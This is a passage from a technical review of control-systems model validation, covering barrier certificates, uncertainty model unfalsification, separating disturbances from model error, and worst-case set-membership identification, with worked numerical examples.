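is a barrier certificate. Its rate of change along any solution is 1 − 2p, which is never positive because p is at least 0.5. At time 0, B is at most −1/0.95² = −1.11. At time 4, it is at least 4 − 1/0.55² = 0.69. The measured x had fallen too slowly for any allowed p, and the proof needed no simulation.

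Here B can be found by hand because the equation has a simple solution. For larger models, the computer searches among polynomials of a chosen degree. For B to have the two properties, certain polynomials must never be negative, which is NP-hard to test from degree four upwards. Prajna's method instead requires these polynomials to be sums of squares of other polynomials. This guarantees that they are never negative and makes the search a convex problem. If the search fails, the engineer can try a higher degree, but a failed search is not evidence for the model.

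Anderson and Papachristodoulou also use sums of squares to compute a lower limit on the error of the best possible fit. If that limit exceeds the measurement accuracy, no allowed choice of parameters can make the model fit the data to within that accuracy, and the engineer has to change the equations.

Barrier certificates have since become a common tool for safety verification. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) replaced the later measurement with an unsafe region, so that the same kind of function proves that the model never enters that region. Verification software can also be used to test a model against data. If it computes an outer approximation of the model's reachable set and a later measurement lies outside the approximation, the measurement refutes the model, provided that the initial states, inputs and noise were within the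 assumed limits.

For a fixed degree, the computation needed for the search grows polynomially with the number of states. Each recorded trajectory also adds constraints, which becomes a problem for large datasets. *A sublinear algorithm for barrier-certificate-based data-driven model validation of dynamical systems* addresses this problem. According to the 2026 survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, the algorithm uses the multiplicative weights method, an iterative technique that concentrates on the constraints that are hardest to satisfy.

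Halder and Bhattacharya (2014), in *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, object to judging models by sets alone. Suppose a model predicts outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in repeated experiments they all fall between 0.8 and 1. Each output is possible under the model, so none refutes it, yet the model describes the system poorly. Halder and Bhattacharya compare the predicted and observed distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They can then estimate the probability that the model is valid to within a chosen tolerance. The method requires the engineer to specify probabilities for the initial states and parameters and to collect enough data to estimate a distribution. The objection matters less for a worst-case guarantee, which only requires that the set contain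 everything the system can do.

### A small aircraft

Simulation models of aircraft are usually too complicated for tests based on optimization. Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas, in *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models Using Flight Test Data*, therefore used a simpler measure, Theil's inequality coefficient, which comes from economic forecasting. For a simulated record x and a flight record x̃, it is

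‖x − x̃‖/(‖x‖ + ‖x̃‖),

where ‖x‖ is the root mean square of the record. The coefficient is 0 for identical records and can be at most 1.

For a linear model with one input and one output, the multiplicative error bound used in robust control limits the coefficient ‖x − x̃‖/(‖x‖ + ‖x̃‖), where x is the nominal response and x̃ the measured one. If the error is at most a fraction w of the nominal response, then ‖x − x̃‖ is at most w‖x‖ and ‖x̃‖ is at least (1 − w)‖x‖, so the coefficient is at most w/(2 − w). With w = 0.25 the limit is about 0.14, and in an experiment without disturbances a higher value would refute the uncertainty model.

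No such formula exists for nonlinear models, so Dorobantu and colleagues relied on random simulations. Their unmanned aircraft had a mass of 1.5 kg, a wingspan of 1.27 metres and a cruising speed of 17 m/s. The uncertainty model allowed errors of 25% in the effect of the aileron and rudder commands and 10% in the coupling between the two. They represented turbulence by adding random signals with an amplitude of 5 degrees to the commands. They ran 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen errors and calculated how much each differed from the nominal simulation. They then calculated the same difference for several flights in which the aircraft followed a series of step changes in roll angle.

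For roll rate and roll angle, the coefficients from the flights were within the range of the simulated ones, so the model passed. For yaw rate, they were above the simulated range, so the model failed, although the curves had looked similar by eye.

Passing or failing this test is less conclusive than passing or failing Smith and Doyle's. Passing does not show that the model can reproduce the flight, because the flight can differ from the nominal simulation by a typical amount but in a way that no allowed error would produce. Failing does not strictly prove that the model can't reproduce it, since 1,000 random simulations may not include the worst allowed case. Still, the method works with any simulator, and it revealed a discrepancy that visual inspection had missed.

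Dorobantu and colleagues attribute the yaw result to turbulence stronger than the model allowed and suggest adding more turbulence to the model's yaw axis. With enough added turbulence, the model would pass even if the real cause was an error in its yaw dynamics.

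## Can an uncertainty model fit all the data and still mislead?

As in the aircraft test, an engineer can attribute any residual entirely to disturbance or entirely to model error. Smith and Doyle therefore called choosing bounds for the two a "poorly posed problem" and knew of no systematic theory for doing it. The choice matters because some uncertainty models fit every measurement and still lead to guarantees that the real system violates.

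### The trade-off curve

Kosut (1995), in *Uncertainty model unfalsification*, computed the whole range of bounds that fit the data instead of picking one pair. Let σ bound the root mean square of the disturbance, and let δ bound the gain of the model error. For each δ, Kosut computed the smallest σ with which the uncertainty model can still reproduce the data. Plotted against δ, these values form a curve, and the data refute exactly the pairs below it.

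In an earlier example, the inputs 1 and 0.5 came with the residuals 0.4 and 0.6. If the model error is linear and may vary over time, the curve is the straight line

σ = 0.51 − 0.79δ.

If δ is zero, the disturbance accounts for all of the residuals, so σ is their root mean square. If σ is zero, δ is 0.645, the smallest gain that reproduces the residuals without any disturbance. The pair δ = 0.3 and σ = 0.27 lies between these extremes. All three models fit the data exactly, so the data provide no basis for preferring one.

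The curve also depends on the kind of model error allowed. In a second paper, *Uncertainty model unfalsification*, Kosut and Anderson (1997) plotted curves for different kinds of error using the same data. For the earlier record with residuals 1 and −1, all the curves start at σ = 1, but they end at δ = 1 for time-varying errors and at δ = 2.41 for time-invariant ones. A larger class of errors offers more ways to explain a record, so it never needs a larger disturbance.

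Raising either bound cannot refute a model that fits the data, because the disturbance and model error that explained the data are still allowed. An engineer can make any model of this form fit the data by raising a bound. If the bound is high enough, no feasible experiment can refute the model, which makes it *unfalsifiable*. For example, suppose a sensor reports a pendulum's angle as a number between −180 and 180 degrees. A model that allows sensor noise of up to 360 degrees fits every record the sensor can produce, even when the sensor is attached to a different machine.

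A very permissive uncertainty model can still exclude the real system, because a larger set helps only if it allows for the right kind of error. If δ is zero, the set allows for no model error, however large σ is.

### Preferring the smallest set

In the 1980s Jan Willems proposed the opposite rule, to prefer the smallest set that survives. He treated a model as the set of all signals it permits, and his slogan, in the European Embedded Control Institute's *Deterministic Identification* (2010), was "Modeling is forbidding". He called one model more powerful than another if it permits only some of the other's signals. The *most powerful unfalsified model* is the smallest model in a chosen class that contains the observed data.

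Suppose the data are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule "each value is twice the previous one" permits this sequence and its multiples. The rule

w(t+2) = 5w(t+1) − 6w(t)

permits them too, but it also permits 1, 3, 9, 27. Neither rule conflicts with the data, and Willems's principle selects the doubling rule because it forbids more.

The engineer has to choose the model class first. Otherwise the smallest set consistent with the data would contain only the recorded sequence, and any new experiment would refute it. Willems worked with linear time-invariant models and noise-free data. In *The Set of Linear Time-Invariant Unfalsified Models with Bounded Complexity is Affine*, Mishra and Markovsky adapted the principle to finite records by fixing the number of inputs and minimizing the model's order. They also derived the conditions under which the resulting model is the true system.

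When the data are noisy, there is usually no single smallest set. Moving along Kosut's curve reduces one bound and raises the other, so no model on the curve contains another. To identify a smallest set, the engineer has to choose how to measure size.

Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, compared two such choices. Their optimistic method finds the smallest uncertainty that could explain the data. Their pessimistic method finds a set that covers every uncertainty the data permit. For example, suppose the model is "next x = x + u + d" and the sensor has an error of up to 0.1. The sensor reads 0, the engineer applies u = 1, and the sensor then reads −0.5. The value of d was between −1.7 and −1.3, depending on the sensor errors. The optimistic bound on |d| is therefore 1.3, and the pessimistic one is 1.7.

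Hühnerbein and colleagues proved that new data can raise the optimistic bound but never lower it. The pessimistic bound can rise or fall, and it does not exist if the measurements do not limit the uncertainty. They tested both methods on a simulated pendulum on a cart, using a linear model. All the uncertainty came from the linearization, so it depended on the state, but the model represented it as a disturbance of limited size. Swings larger than those in the record could therefore exceed both bounds.

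### A correct proof about the wrong set

The consequences can be much worse when the residual depends on the input. Suppose a technician has connected an actuator the wrong way round, and it also delivers only half its rated effect. The nominal model and the real system are

model: next x = x + u

real system: next x = x − 0.5u.

The engineer does not know about the fault and runs tests with inputs between −1 and 1. The residual is −1.5u, so it never exceeds 1.5 in size. The engineer takes it for a disturbance and adopts the uncertainty model

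next x = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 1.5.

No experiment with inputs in this range can refute the model. Choosing the smallest set does not help either, because 1.5 is the smallest disturbance bound that is consistent with a test at u = 1.

Now the engineer closes the loop with u = −x. In the model, x and u cancel and the next state is d, so |x| provably stays within 1.5 from the first step onwards, wherever it starts. Reachability software would confirm this result. In the real system, however, the next state is 1.5x, so a state that starts at 0.1 exceeds the bound at the seventh step, when it reaches 1.71.

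The data eventually contradict the model, but too late to be useful. Under this controller, the model predicts that the next state will equal d, so the residual equals the new state. The residual first exceeds 1.5 at the same step that the state leaves the range the engineer had proved safe.

The engineer could instead have described the same residual as an error in the actuator's gain:

next x = x + (1 + δ)u, with |δ| ≤ 1.5.

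This model allows actuator gains from −0.5 to 2.5. With a controller u = −kx, the state is multiplied at each step by 1 minus k times the actuator's gain. If k is positive, the state grows when the gain is −0.5. If k is negative, it grows when the gain is 2.5, and if k is zero, it stays constant. No value of k can therefore guarantee that the state returns to zero, which is the right conclusion when the direction the actuator pushes is unknown.

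The engineer can also divide the residual between the two explanations. Every row of this table fits every test with |u| ≤ 1:

| Bound on gain error | Bound on disturbance | Limit on the state "proved" for u = −x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | none |

For a gain error δ below 1 and a disturbance bound D, the limit on the state is D/(1 − δ), if it starts within that limit. The real system exceeds all three finite limits unless it starts at exactly zero.

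The gain model is conservative because its bound is symmetric. If the engineer treats the gain as an unknown parameter and computes its feasible set, a single noise-free measurement narrows that set to −0.5. The controller u = x then halves the state at every step.

The disturbance model holds for inputs between −1 and 1, and the engineer's mistake was to use it outside that range. If the claim covers only |u| ≤ 1, a proof must also show that the controller never exceeds that limit. With u = −x, |x| must therefore stay within 1. But the model allows a state inside that range to jump to 1.5, so the proof fails, as it should. Limiting the actuator to ±1 would not make the proof work, because the model then allows a large state to grow by 0.5 per step, as the real system does.

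Combining both parts of the residual in one disturbance is common. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) defines a "total disturbance" for a linear system with true matrices A and B and model matrices Ā and B̄:

total disturbance = (A − Ā)x + (B − B̄)u + w.

In the actuator example, the middle term is −1.5u. The controller in that paper may occasionally let the state leave its limits, so those limits don't imply a bound on the total disturbance. The simulations use a conservative estimate based on residuals instead. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) likewise attributes the entire mismatch to a disturbance set for each of its three benchmark systems. In one test, the mismatch includes a state-dependent force on a cart. Such sets are reliable only for states and inputs like those in the data.

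### A disturbance must not depend on the input

*A discussion of “unknown-but-bounded” disturbances in system identification* (Hjalmarsson and Ljung, 1993) defines a disturbance by its independence from the input. The residual −1.5u depends on the input u, so under this definition it is model error, even though it stays within a fixed bound.

Oomen and Bosgra (2008) explain in *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control* that being optimistic or pessimistic about the bounds does not ensure that the disturbance is independent of the input. An optimistic test lets the disturbance reproduce the input's effect, while a pessimistic test has it work perfectly against the input.

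Restricting the disturbance alone does not keep it uncorrelated with the input either. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, notes that limiting the disturbance's root mean square does not prevent this correlation. Requiring the disturbance to resemble white noise does not help if the test input u is white noise, because a disturbance of −1.5u is then white noise too.

*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) uses another condition, that one constant linear model must fit the measurements left after subtracting a candidate disturbance record. This excludes many candidates, but by itself it would not determine the gain in the actuator example, because a gain of −0.5 fits the data if nothing is subtracted and a gain of 1 fits if −1.5u is subtracted.

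An engineer who can choose the input can better test whether the disturbance depends on it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each input is 1 or −1, and the residual has the opposite sign from the input ten times in a row. If the disturbance did not depend on the input, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The calculation assumes nothing about the distribution of the disturbance, because the randomness comes from the coin.

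Hjalmarsson and Ljung showed that estimates can converge to the true parameters even if the disturbance is merely bounded, provided that the engineer can choose the input. A simple case shows why. Let y = θu + d with |d| ≤ D, and let a coin choose between u = 1 and u = −1. Since u² is always 1, multiplying each output by its input and averaging over N measurements gives

average of uy = θ + average of ud.

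The coin flips make the signs of the terms ud random, so the terms largely cancel. The estimate's root-mean-square error is at most D/√N, or 0.05 for D = 0.5 and 100 measurements. If d could depend on u, it could equal 0.5u in every measurement, and the estimate would be wrong by 0.5 however long the experiment lasted.

### Repeating the same input

Oomen and Bosgra separate the two parts by repeating one input signal many times. Once the system has settled, the input has the same effect in every period, and any differences between periods come from the disturbance. They proceed as follows:

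1. Apply a periodic input and compute the output's frequency content separately for each period.
2. Use the variation between periods to estimate the size of the disturbance at each frequency.
3. Convert this estimate into a hard bound that holds with a chosen probability. For 95%, the bound is 1.73 times the root-mean-square size.
4. Find the smallest model error that explains the complete record together with a disturbance inside the bound.

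More periods help because the effect of the input adds up while the disturbance partly cancels. Over n periods, the disturbance shrinks relative to the input by a factor of √n.

For illustration, suppose the input has size 1 at some frequency, and the disturbance there can reach 1 in a single period. If the average residual over all periods is 0.1, the model error must lie in these ranges:

| Periods | Disturbance left in the average, up to about | Model error |
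|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 to 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

Oomen and Bosgra's method computes the lower end of such a range. They tested it on a simulated system with two inputs and two outputs. In the nominal model, each input affected only the corresponding output. The simulated system also had cross-connections with gains of 0.1 and −0.1, so the true model error had a gain of 0.1. They applied a sinusoid of amplitude 0.4 to both inputs and added random disturbances to the outputs.

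After 10 periods, the estimated model error was 0. The disturbance could account for the entire residual, so the record contained no evidence that the model was wrong. The estimate rose with more periods and was close to 0.1 by 10,000.

Short records thus make the estimated model error too low, which is more dangerous for a robust controller than an estimate that is too high. Oomen and Bosgra also recommend choosing a probability close to 1 in step 3, so that a poor record does not produce an unrealistically large model error. This raises the disturbance bound and lowers the estimated model error further. The upper end of the range would suit a safety guarantee better, and it also approaches the true value as the record gets longer.

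Increasing the input has a similar effect to adding periods. In a linear system, model error grows in proportion to the input, but an independent disturbance does not. In the actuator example, a single test with u = 2 produces a residual of −3 and refutes the disturbance bound of 1.5, though larger inputs may be unsafe or beyond what the actuator can deliver.

Another option is to measure the disturbance while the input is zero. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) does this near a resting point at the origin, where the next state consists almost entirely of disturbance. The error of this estimate is at most a Lipschitz constant times the distance from the origin. The method does not show whether the disturbance is the same elsewhere. A drone, for instance, may encounter stronger turbulence in fast flight than while hovering.

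Separating outside disturbances from model error also shows what further work can reduce. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) separates them because better identification reduces only the model error. Its case study uses simulated data without noise or disturbances, so the entire residual is model error. In real recordings, the residual also includes the effects of noise or disturbances.

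### When experiments cannot separate the two

Many systems cannot be run thousands of times under identical conditions. Repeating a 10-second manoeuvre 10,000 times takes 28 hours, during which batteries drain and parts wear. A car in traffic never encounters the same situation twice.

A disturbance that repeats along with the input also misleads the method. Mains hum at 50 Hz completes exactly 50 cycles in a one-second input period, so it is identical in every period and looks like model error. With a period of 1.01 seconds, the hum reverses its sign from one period to the next and cancels. A steady draught repeats with any period, but the engineer can identify it by changing the size of the input, because the draught stays the same.

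Unmeasured states cause the opposite mistake. If a motor loses torque as it warms up, later periods differ from earlier ones, and the method counts the difference as disturbance even though the inputs caused the heating. Oomen and Bosgra assume that such transient effects are negligible and that the system is linear and time-invariant. For a nonlinear system, averaging over many periods can still reduce the disturbance, but the resulting estimate of model error applies only to the repeated input.

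Even in a linear system, one experiment tests only one combination of inputs. Oomen and Bosgra point out that an engineer needs several experiments to cover all the directions in which the inputs can act. If the uncertainty model contains several blocks of model error, it is also unclear which block is responsible for the observed error.

Feedback is a more serious problem because it makes the input depend on earlier disturbances. Suppose the model "next x = x + u" is exactly right, apart from a gust d that changes slowly:

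new gust = 0.8 × old gust + a random change.

With the controller u = −x, each state equals the previous gust, so each input is the previous gust with its sign reversed. The residual is the new gust, which is

−0.8u + a random change.

This looks like a gain error of −0.8, but the model has no gain error. An engineer can avoid the mistake by adding to the loop a test signal that does not depend on the gusts, then examining how the system responds to it. Oomen and Bosgra's approach also covers systems under feedback, but it then has to describe the system as a ratio of two stable parts, called coprime factors.

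Feedback can also hide model error. Gevers, Codrons and De Bruyne (1999), in *Model validation in closed loop*, extended Ljung's method for estimating how the residual depends on the input. They found that a model that fails validation on data recorded without feedback can pass on data recorded under feedback. This may be because the controller suppresses some of the signals that would reveal the error.

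## How much data do worst-case bounds need, and how loose are they?

Repeating an experiment averages out a disturbance only if the disturbance does not depend on the input. Around 1990 several theorists studied *worst-case identification*, the problem of what an engineer can guarantee without that assumption, when the disturbance may take the worst possible values within a known bound.

### A game against the noise

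Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett proposed a version in 1991 that measures the error in the H∞ norm, the peak error of the frequency response, because robust control needs a bound of that kind. Tse, Dahleh and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Optimal Asymptotic Identification Under Bounded Disturbances*, used the ℓ1 norm instead, the sum of the absolute errors in all the impulse-response coefficients. This sum equals the model's largest possible error in predicting the output for inputs between −1 and 1.

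Tse and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses the estimation method and inputs of size at most 1. An adversary chooses the real system and a disturbance of size at most δ.

The adversary can always force an error of δ, because the disturbance may depend on the input. In the earlier model y = θu + d, the sensor reads zero for every input if θ = δ and d = −δu, and also if θ = −δ and d = δu. These two values of θ are 2δ apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least δ for one of them.

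Tse and colleagues proved this lower limit for every non-trivial set of candidate systems. They also found that, for any convex set symmetric about zero, either suitable inputs eventually bring the error down to 2δ or less, or no finite number of experiments guarantees any finite error. The set of all stable linear systems falls in the first case. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs brings no significant improvement.

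### Why plain least squares does not converge

The worst-case error cannot vanish while noise remains, so the H∞ theorists adopted a weaker requirement. They call an algorithm *convergent* if its worst-case error goes to zero when the amount of data first goes to infinity and the noise bound ε then goes to zero.

Milanese and Taragna distinguish *tuned* algorithms, which use the constants in the prior assumptions, such as ε and the L and ρ in the decay condition |h_k| ≤ Lρᵏ, from *untuned* algorithms, which do not. Untuned algorithms are attractive because engineers seldom know these constants. But Partington proved in 1992 that no untuned algorithm that is linear in the data converges, so ordinary least squares does not converge.

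Suppose an engineer measures the frequency response at n equally spaced frequencies, with noise of at most ε in each measurement, and computes the n impulse-response coefficients that reproduce all the measurements. Between the measured frequencies, the noise contributions can add up to an error of about 2.4ε for 10 frequencies, 5.4ε for 1,000 and 9.8ε for a million. This worst-case error grows only logarithmically but without limit, so for any fixed ε the guarantee gets worse with more data.

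The engineer can smooth the response by multiplying the coefficient at time k by 1 − |k|/n. Every value of the smoothed response is then a weighted average of the measurements with no negative weights, so the noise contributes at most ε. However, this works only if the model also has coefficients at negative times, which means it responds before its input arrives. Deleting those coefficients is another linear step, and it brings the amplification back.

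Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett avoided this with a nonlinear second stage, which searches for the causal model closest to the smoothed one. If the smoothed model is within a distance e of the real system, the closest causal model is also within e of the smoothed one, because the real system is itself causal. The causal model is therefore within 2e of the real system.

With the weights above, smoothing adds an error of at most Lρ/((1 − ρ)²n). For L = 1, ρ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, e is about 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The final error is then at most about 0.14 if the engineer has measured enough frequencies.

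The engineer can compute this model without knowing L, ρ or ε, but needs all three to compute the error bound. Milanese and Taragna warn that the model may contradict the data or the prior assumptions, and that such bounds can be very conservative because they limit the global error instead of the local error. Tuned linear algorithms can also converge, such as least squares with a penalty on late coefficients that depends on L, ρ and ε.

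### Half a million samples for twenty coefficients

Knowing that an error of 2δ is eventually achievable is of little use if "eventually" is too long. Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*, worked out the length of the experiment for systems with N impulse-response coefficients:

y(t) = h₁u(t−1) + … + h_N u(t−N) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ δ.

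The diameter of the feasible set, the largest ℓ1 distance between two of its members, measures its size. The smallest diameter an engineer can guarantee is 2δ.

A single pulse of size 1 already gives a finite set. Each coefficient then appears once in the output with an error of up to δ, so the diameter is at most 2Nδ, or 40δ for 20 coefficients. Repeating the pulse does not improve the guarantee, because the adversary can repeat the same errors. To guarantee 2δ, the shortest sufficient experiment has a length between

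2^(N−1) + N − 1 and 2^N + N − 1 samples.

For N = 20 this means at least 524,307 samples, or almost an hour and a half at 100 samples per second. For N = 30 it means at least 537 million, or 62 days.

The proof again uses a system and its negative that can both give a measured output of zero. For N = 3 and a constant input of 1, the system with coefficients δ/2, δ/2 and −δ/2 never produces an output larger than δ, so a permitted disturbance can cancel it. Another permitted disturbance cancels the output of the negative system. The measured output is then zero for both systems, although they are 3δ apart.

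To tell this pair apart, the experimenter needs three successive inputs with the signs −, +, + or +, −, −. When these inputs are at full size, the three terms add up to 1.5δ, which is more than any permitted disturbance can cancel. Each other pattern of three signs, or its opposite, is needed to tell apart another such pair, so the input has to contain every pattern or its opposite. The six inputs 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 meet this requirement, and six is the lower limit for N = 3.

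With N coefficients there are 2^(N−1) pairs of opposite sign patterns, and each new sample completes only one more run of N signs, which gives the lower bound on the number of samples needed. The upper bound comes from sequences that contain all 2^N patterns. Poolla had told Dahleh in January 1992 that the time needed was exponential, and Kacewicz and Milanese had derived a similar lower bound.

### Accepting a larger error

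Dahleh and colleagues then asked whether an engineer who accepts a diameter of 2Kδ, with K above 1, can manage with far fewer samples. They proved that the experiment must have at least

2^(N·f(1/K) − 1) − N + 2⌊N/K⌋ − 1

samples, where ⌊N/K⌋ is N/K rounded down and

f(α) = 1 − H((1 − α)/2), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The proof picks a system at random, with every coefficient equal to Kδ/N or −Kδ/N. Its output exceeds δ only when its signs match those of the recent inputs unusually well, which has probability at most 2·2^(−N·f(1/K)) at any given moment. If the experiment is too short, there is therefore some choice of signs for which the output never exceeds δ, so the system goes undetected. That system and its negative are 2Kδ apart.

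For K = 2, f is about 0.19, so each additional coefficient multiplies the required length by 1.14 instead of 2. The lower bound is about 240,000 samples at N = 100 but only 25 at N = 30, which is fewer samples than coefficients and so rules out almost nothing. For K = 4, f falls to about 0.046, and the bound is uninformative even at N = 100.

Dahleh and colleagues call this theorem as disappointing as the first one. For long impulse responses that is fair, because the exponent is exact in the limit of large N. They show that a random sequence of 1s and −1s only slightly longer than 2^(N·f(1/K)) almost always suffices, and that nothing much shorter does. But for N of 20 or 30, which they mention as common in practice, the theorem leaves open whether a modest experiment would be enough for K = 2. How large N must be depends heavily on the sampling rate. A response that shrinks by 20% per sample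 falls to about a thousandth of its initial size after 30 samples, while one that shrinks by 2% per sample takes about 340.

### Is the adversary realistic?

In these proofs, the disturbance is the hidden system's output with the sign reversed. It therefore depends on the input, which makes it model error under Hjalmarsson and Ljung's definition. Noise in a sensor such as a thermometer or gyroscope does not track the input this precisely.

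However, the disturbance δ in Tse and colleagues' work may include not only sensor noise but also the effects of nonlinearity and of changes in the system over time, and these effects can depend on the input. If an engineer puts everything that a linear model misses into one bounded disturbance, a good sensor is therefore not enough to rule out the disturbance that the adversary would choose.

Worst-case experiment design is still an active subject. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026), in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, note that guarantees for finite data had so far been almost entirely limited to systems with finite impulse responses. They study linear systems whose states the engineer can measure, with a disturbance of size at most ε at each step. After T samples, the radius of the feasible set is at most

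√T · ε/σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of recorded states and inputs. It is large if the data cover every direction well. If the signals keep the same size, σ grows at most in proportion to √T, so this bound levels off however long the experiment lasts. If all the recorded signals are twice as large, the bound halves. Against worst-case noise, larger signals therefore do more than longer experiments, as far as the equipment and the linear model allow.

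Prior knowledge can eliminate the remaining error, but only in special cases. Shakouri and colleagues prove that an input can guarantee exact identification under such noise only if the candidate systems are at least some minimum distance apart. In one of their examples, two unknown parameters are integers between −5 and 5, which leaves 121 candidates. The three inputs 44, 4 and 0 always identify the right one when ε is 0.01. Most physical parameters, such as masses and lengths, are not restricted to separate values.

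### When the noise is random

Worst-case bounds can be tighter if the noise cannot correlate with the input. Milanese and Taragna report a 1997 result by Venkatesh and Dahleh that does not require the noise to be random. If the noise is nearly uncorrelated with every sinusoid, a suitable input makes the feasible set shrink to a single system, although the noise bound stays the same.

With random noise it is also possible to say how fast the set shrinks. Let y = θ + e, where e is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper end of the feasible interval is the smallest measurement plus 0.5. It lies above the true θ by the distance between the lowest noise value so far and −0.5. After T measurements that distance is 1/(T + 1) on average, and the same holds at the other end:

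| Measurements | Average width of the feasible interval | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |

The error of the mean shrinks only as 1/√T because the mean gives all measurements equal weight. The feasible interval depends on the two most extreme measurements, which carry the most information if the noise distribution cuts off sharply at its bounds.

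The advantage disappears when the noise distribution has no sharp edge. Suppose the noise has a triangular distribution on the same range, so values near ±0.5 are rare. After 10,000 measurements, the average width of the interval is 0.0125, and the typical error of the mean is 0.002.

In a dynamical system, each state depends on earlier noise, which complicates the proof. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, derived the first convergence rate for this case. They make these assumptions:

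- The noise values are independent over time and identically distributed, with zero mean, and each component stays within ±w.
- Each component comes arbitrarily close to both w and −w with positive probability.
- States and inputs stay bounded, and they keep varying in all directions.

If the probability of coming within a small distance of the limit is at least proportional to that distance, as it is for uniform noise, the diameter of the feasible set shrinks roughly as

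n^1.5 · (n + m)²/T

for n states and m inputs. The corresponding bound for least squares is √(n + m)/√T. Taken literally and without their constants, the two formulas cross at about 7 million samples for a system with 12 states and 4 inputs, and only beyond that point is the set-membership bound the smaller one. Li and colleagues suspect that the strong dependence on dimension comes from their proof, because it did not appear in their simulations.

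Later work relaxed some assumptions. Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, replaced the box that bounds the noise with a general convex set. Yi, Lu and Yu (2026), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, extended the 1/T rate to bilinear systems, in which the input also multiplies the state. They allow the mean square of the state to grow as a power of time, but require symmetric noise whose distribution has a single peak. The number of samples they need grows as n^3.5·m^5. Musavi and colleagues, as described earlier, obtained the 1/T rate for nonlinear systems with known analytic features.

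Even when the noise is random rather than adversarial, the system may not visit informative states, as in the earlier counterexample by Musavi and colleagues. In their version for unbounded noise, the system has n state variables, and one feature is zero until the length of the state vector exceeds n. The inputs and noise are standard Gaussian, so their sum typically has a length of only about √(2n). The probability of reaching the region where the feature is nonzero falls exponentially with n, so the number of samples needed to learn that feature's parameter grows exponentially.

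### A noise bound that is too large or too small

All the 1/T rates require the engineer to know the noise bound exactly. If the assumed bound is too large, the feasible set still contains the true system but stops shrinking. In the example with uniform noise, an assumed bound of 0.6 instead of 0.5 leaves an interval at least 0.2 wide, no matter how many measurements follow. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the feasible set's diameter is at most the sum of a term that shrinks at the usual rate and a term proportional to the excess in the bound times √n.

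If the assumed bound is too small, enough data will make the set empty, but before that there can be a dangerous period when the set excludes the true θ without being empty. Suppose the engineer assumes a bound of 0.45 for the same uniform noise. Each measurement has a 10% chance of having noise beyond ±0.45, and one such measurement is enough to exclude the true θ. The set becomes empty only when two measurements differ by more than 0.9.

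| Measurements | True θ excluded | Set empty | True θ excluded without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% | 3% |

After 10 measurements, the engineer is more likely to have a wrong set that looks normal than an empty set, which would warn of the error. The rarer large noise values are, the longer the engineer goes without that warning.

Estimating the noise bound from the data does not solve this by itself. The smallest bound consistent with the data never exceeds the true one, so using it can exclude the true system. Li and colleagues add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and prove that the resulting set contains the true system with high probability and still shrinks roughly as 1/T. But the margin depends on how often the noise comes near its limit, which the engineer has to know or assume.

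The tests used a simulated linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion. With either uniform or truncated Gaussian noise, the feasible sets were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster, whether the algorithm received the exact bound or estimated it with the margin. Results with bounds 2 to 10 times too large agreed with the theory.

For Gaussian noise, no finite bound is correct, and the ordinary feasible set eventually becomes empty whatever bound the engineer picks. The method by Brändle and colleagues described earlier avoids this, but its guaranteed rate is slower.

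### Confidence regions without a noise bound

Campi and Weyer (2010), in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Sets for the Parameters of Linear Transfer Functions*, assumed no bound on the noise. The noise can have any size, any distribution and a non-zero mean, and its values can depend on each other. But the engineer must choose a random input that is independent of the noise.

For the model y = θu + d, again with coin-toss inputs of 1 or −1, the method works as follows:

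1. For a candidate value of θ, compute the product u(y − θu) for every measurement.
2. Draw 19 random subsets of the measurements and add up the products in each.
3. Keep the candidate if at least two of the sums are positive and at least two are negative.

For the true θ, each product equals ud, and the coin makes its sign random. Suppose the engineer sorts the 19 sums together with zero, which is the sum over an empty subset. The signs are random, so zero is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Step 3 rejects the true θ only if zero takes one of the two lowest or two highest places, which happens with probability 4/20. The set therefore contains the true θ with probability exactly 80%, for any number of measurements. With 999 subsets and at least 25 sums required on each side of zero, the probability is 95%.

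In Campi and Weyer's simulation with noise of mean 0.5 and variance 0.1, the 80% interval ran from 0.874 to 1.119. When they reduced the variance to 0.001 and the mean to zero, the same method gave a narrower interval. They also estimated 95% regions for two parameters from 1,000 measurements. In a million repetitions, the regions contained the true parameters 95.1% of the time, with or without a constant bias in the noise.

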